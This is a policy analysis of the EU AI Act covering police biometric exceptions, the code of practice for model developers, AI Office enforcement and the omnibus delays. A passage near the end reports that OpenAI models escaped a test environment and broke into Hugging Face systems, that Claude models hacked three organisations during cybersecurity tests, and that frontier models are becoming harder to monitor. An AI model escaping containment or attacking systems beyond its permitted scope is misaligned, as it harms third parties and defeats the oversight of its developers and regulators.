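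The legal argument for the exemption is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The objection concerns private contractors. In Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, a lawyer working for the centre-right group in Parliament says the exemption contradicts European law and every constitution. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the same outlet that it conflicts with 2020 and 2022 rulings of the European Court of Justice.

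The Act still covers ordinary policing, even when the police use a system that an intelligence service bought for its own work. But the Act does not define national security. A government that treats a protest movement as a security threat could try to avoid the Act's authorisation and reporting requirements, and a court would have to decide whether that was lawful.

### Did the written text match the deal?

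The negotiators reached a political agreement on Friday night, but staff still had to write much of the legal text. According to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*, the deal as announced allowed after-the-fact remote biometric identification (post RBI) only for targeted searches for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes.

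Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and her group's shadow rapporteur for the law, objected to the draft of 22 December. Table.Media reported in January 2024 that she found it "unspeakable" that Spain had let the text depart from the trilogue agreement in crucial points. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, which draws on Politico, gives as her main example that police could now use facial recognition on recordings without court approval.

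The article contains no reply from Spain or the rapporteurs. *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, a statement by the civil-liberties coalition Reclaim Your Face, says that Spain's representatives had promised that nothing of substance would change after 8 December. It also says that Parliament agreed to the changes under pressure from governments reportedly led by France. If so, Parliament's negotiators share responsibility for them.

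Hahn was right about the seriousness of the crime, because Article 26(10) lacks the announced limit to serious crimes and applies to anyone suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence". Her point about court approval is only partly true of the adopted law. Most targeted searches require authorisation, though not necessarily from a court, and the first identification does not require it. The announcement was not detailed enough to show whether the negotiators had agreed to that exception on 8 December.

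### The arguments over police exceptions

The best argument for exceptions is that police may need facial recognition in rare emergencies. If they have a photograph of a kidnapper and know that he is heading for one of three stations, a full ban would stop them from using it on the cameras already there. The exceptions for victims and imminent attacks are for cases like this, where a few hours matter and officers cannot watch every screen.

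The argument for the Act's rules on recorded footage is that they restrict what police already do. Reclaim Your Face, which opposes the technology, complained that member states were using retrospective facial recognition "with abandon". Rejecting the deal would not have stopped this. The Act at least requires a link to an offence and a record of each search, and governments can pass stricter laws or ban the practice.

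Opponents reply that to find the robber at the station, the system has to scan every passenger's face, so "targeted" describes the watch list and not the people under surveillance. If the system wrongly flags one face in 10,000 and 200,000 people pass through the station in a day, the police will get about 20 false alerts a day. The rule against relying on a match alone should prevent wrongful convictions, but it may not prevent officers from stopping those 20 people.

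Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP, thought the exceptions could become permanent. He wrote in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that European arrest warrants were out for more than 6,000 people for the listed offences, enough to justify constant surveillance of any public space. This overstates what the law permits, since an authority has to limit each search in time, place and person. But it is a fair warning about what could happen if authorities routinely approve long lists of suspects.

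Breyer's criticism of the rules for recordings is stronger. Without a minimum level of seriousness for the offence, he wrote, cities could use facial recognition against homeless people for trespassing or against graffiti sprayers for property damage. Police could also use it to identify demonstrators, as they did after the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg.

Austria's government agreed with much of this. In a statement of 2 February 2024 (*AT Protokollerklärung*, 2024), it called the exceptions for real-time RBI too far-reaching and the safeguards important but insufficient. It wanted post RBI, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation on the list of banned practices. It also questioned whether a law regulating a market should cover policing at all, because the needs and risks are so different from those of commercial AI. Austria nevertheless voted for the Act that day, when the ambassadors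 approved it unanimously, and repeated its objections before the final adoption in May. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that the French interior ministry, by contrast, was satisfied with the police exceptions.

### The rules in practice

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. It described enforcement as highly scattered, with different bans often assigned to different authorities in one country.

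The European Commission published its interpretation in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

Real-time RBI remains illegal for police in any member state that has not passed a law allowing it. Denmark is exempt from the police biometrics rules under its opt-out from EU justice policy, as DATUREX's *Recital 41* shows. In spring 2024, Ella Jakubowska of the digital-rights network EDRi wrote on the Reclaim Your Face site that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public.

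Czech police had run facial recognition at Prague airport since 2018, and in September 2024 the government adopted a proposal to legalise such systems at international airports. The Czech group Iuridicum Remedium objected that a court could approve "predefined categories of persons" instead of named individuals, so almost anyone could end up on the watch list. Such categories would be hard to reconcile with the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 35* page calls for an "express and specific" authorisation of each use, and Article 5 allows police to use such systems only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual.

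Authorities have begun to apply this standard. In *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, the Czech lawyer Preuss (2026) describes what he calls the first decision on biometric identification to rely on recital 35. The deciding body examined whether the place was open to the public, how precisely the request limited the area and the period, and whether a less invasive method would work. Preuss does not name the court or say whether it granted the request.

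The safeguards for recorded footage do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the AI omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of systems that includes post RBI, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same date for the whole article. The delay therefore covers the authorisation, the annual reports and the rule against untargeted searches. Until then, only national law and the EU's data protection rules for police limit how officers search recordings for a face.

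## Who claimed to have won, and what happened to the deal

The negotiators all claimed success. Breton, Artigas, Benifei and Tudorache told a press conference late on Friday that the Act balanced innovation with protecting society. They differed over what made it a success and who deserved the credit.

### The claims of victory

Breton (2023), in *The European AI Act is here!*, called the law "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers". He argued that clear rules give companies legal certainty, and that whoever regulates first can set the global standard. He also stressed that the framework for large models was binding, unlike the voluntary schemes elsewhere. He wrote that companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to discourage the EU, for example by arguing that developers should regulate themselves. He did not mention that France, Germany and Italy had asked for much the same thing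 three weeks earlier.

Benifei credited "the resilience of the European Parliament" with putting rights and freedoms at the heart of AI development. Artigas spoke of a "historical achievement" and claimed no particular victory for the governments. According to Agence Europe, Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed on foundation models, while the Council seemed to have had the advantage on security.

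The texts broadly support that verdict, which is awkward for Benifei. The dispute over fundamental rights was sharpest in the second session, on police use of AI, where Parliament gave up the most.

### Critics on both sides

Civil-society groups thought Parliament had conceded too much. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International was disappointed that Parliament had yielded to the governments on facial recognition. Daniel Leufer of Access Now called the duties on most models "very minimal" and expected a long battle over enforcement. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged important safeguards but warned of dangerous loopholes.

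The strongest criticism came from Aida Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute. In Social Europe's *The AI Act*, she called the law "a deregulatory regulation", meant to restrict the industry as little as possible. She wrote that companies could argue that a system on the high-risk list was not really high-risk, and that police could claim urgency to deploy a high-risk tool that had not been checked. She added that large companies would have a reason to hand their riskiest projects to start-ups, because fines for small firms have lower caps.

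These are real weaknesses, but the rules on models were not "deregulatory". The Commission's 2021 draft had hardly covered model developers, so even minimal duties added regulation.

Macron attacked the deal in a speech in Toulouse on 11 December, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. DigitalEurope, a trade association, complained that the rules on foundation models had overturned an approach based on how AI is used.

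Macron's description was partly true of the upper tier, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model certain to belong there at the time. But if Europe had no such models, the heaviest duties placed little burden on European developers at first. His objection is stronger as a warning about the future, since a European company that caught up with the Americans would face the same duties.

### How the deal survived

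The political agreement still needed the governments' approval, and France, Germany and Italy received it coldly. According to Bertuzzi, governments tried informally to influence the text while staff worked on the recitals. They could change little because the negotiators had fixed the operative articles, although Hahn accused Spain of letting the police provisions depart from the deal.

Belgium took over the Council presidency in January 2024 and presented the final text on 24 January. Most governments kept their reservations at first because they had not had time to analyse it. Reopening the substance could have lost Parliament's agreement. Belgium refused to do so and asked governments to accept or reject the text as it stood. It also kept to a tight timetable, partly to limit last-minute lobbying.

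France tried to delay the vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or reject the deal. That plan depended heavily on Germany, the EU's most populous state. Volker Wissing, the liberal digital minister, opposed the law but was isolated in the governing coalition, and the German government decided in the last week of January to support it. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend. It also held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, and did not want a public fight.

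The French government was divided. The economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect rightholders and the interior ministry liked the police exceptions. On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

France attached "strict conditions" to its support. It wanted the EU to apply the law without hampering competitive European models, protect trade secrets, avoid overburdening companies with high-risk duties, and reassess the criteria for the upper tier. These requests concerned implementation and did not change the text. Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

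### Microsoft's investment in Mistral

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership to offer Mistral's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral became public at the same time. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who had worked on the Act, said the talk of European champions now looked like a front for lobbying by American technology companies.

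Arthur Mensch replied that Mistral remained an independent European company and was still committed to releasing open models. He said Microsoft was a distributor of Mistral's products.

The size of the investment supports his claim of independence, since €15 million could hardly buy control of a company that had raised €385 million in December. His reply did not make clear when the two companies had started talking. If they were already negotiating in November, policymakers who defended Mistral as an alternative to the American companies lacked a relevant fact. If the talks began after the trilogue, the investment has no bearing on the earlier lobbying. Either way, Mistral had a motive to lobby without Microsoft's money, because it was building the models that Parliament wanted to regulate.

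### Did self-regulation return through the code of practice?

On the night of the deal, Deutsch (2023) reported in *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* that developers of systemic-risk models would have to sign a "voluntary code of conduct", which sounded like a concession to the non-paper. The Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign, but the code could still have brought back self-regulation if the companies had been able to write it themselves.

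Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters (2025), with companies and other interested groups taking part. The fourth and final version appeared in July 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 40 measures in it, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The companies still had considerable influence. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, recommended the code to them as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", IAPP reported.

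Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). This is some evidence against the view that the industry wrote its own rules, although most of Meta's large competitors accepted the same text.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed that companies could use the code to show compliance. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among the first signatories. By September 2026 the Commission's list named 21 companies, including Anthropic. It also included Elon Musk's xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter, but not the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

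Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that the three governments had wanted to protect, signed the EU's AI Code of Practice. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral and other European companies had shortly before asked for a two-year delay to the Act, and that the Commission declined.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Signatories could expect lighter treatment, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline.

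From August 2025 to August 2026, the arrangement resembled what the non-paper had proposed. Developers had duties under the Act and a code to follow, but the Commission could not fine them. The main difference was that the non-paper left sanctions to a possible later decision, while the Act set a date from which the Commission could impose them.

The code may also last longer than its role as a stopgap suggests. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write the model standards that would replace the code, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

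### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission's powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office is the only body that can enforce these rules. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate:

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, if necessary including source code.
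3. It can require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also settle a case by accepting a company's promises and making them legally binding, as it does in competition law.

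The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as "a first tool of choice", with fines and other formal powers held in reserve. This could work well with a company that wants to comply, but the public cannot easily see what the discussions achieve.

The AI Office's team is small for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly different figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise models alone.

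Reports also disagree about new staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the office was adding 38 people. Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, concluded from the office's staffing that it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. There was political pressure against this. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

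### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected the models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen declined to name the developers.

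The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The duty to publish, which belongs to the lower tier of rules, had by then applied to new models for a year. Older models have until August 2027, so a missing summary was not always a breach. Euractiv had found, however, that many developers provided only cursory information or none.

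The upper tier faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had informed the Commission before going public.

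In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. It followed up in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

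Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed. It exempts research activities, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that legal experts questioned its reach because both incidents happened during testing. According to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises, however, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

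The Commission's case would be stronger for a model already on the market, because the upper-tier duties then clearly cover the risk of escape from human control. The research exemption is a more serious obstacle for a model that existed only inside the laboratory. If the exemption were read broadly, the Act would be weakest while developers are still discovering what a model can do.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. It had announced no formal proceedings over these incidents by then.

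Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the rules are toothless. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of the Digital Services Act taking effect for them, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Critics of self-regulation still have a point about a more basic problem, which is verification. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

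### What the AI omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a set of amendments that mainly delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new GPAI models, both tiers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
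| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus thus left the two tiers for models intact. Although France, Germany and Italy had wanted the Act to regulate uses and not models, the omnibus meant that by December 2026 the Commission could enforce the rules on models while most of the rules on high-risk uses had yet to apply.

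The official reason for the delay was that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, and many national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concedes that this made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Companies building high-risk systems had the law for two years without the standards explaining how to comply. That counts against Breton's description of the Act as a launchpad, which depended on legal certainty.

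The changes affected requirements as well as timing. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient knowledge of AI, only to take measures to support it. Firms that have outgrown the definition of a small business can also use some of the relief that the Act had reserved for smaller ones.

The new ban, by contrast, covers AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A provider can therefore break the ban without intending the abuse, but it is still allowed to develop a model capable of producing such material.
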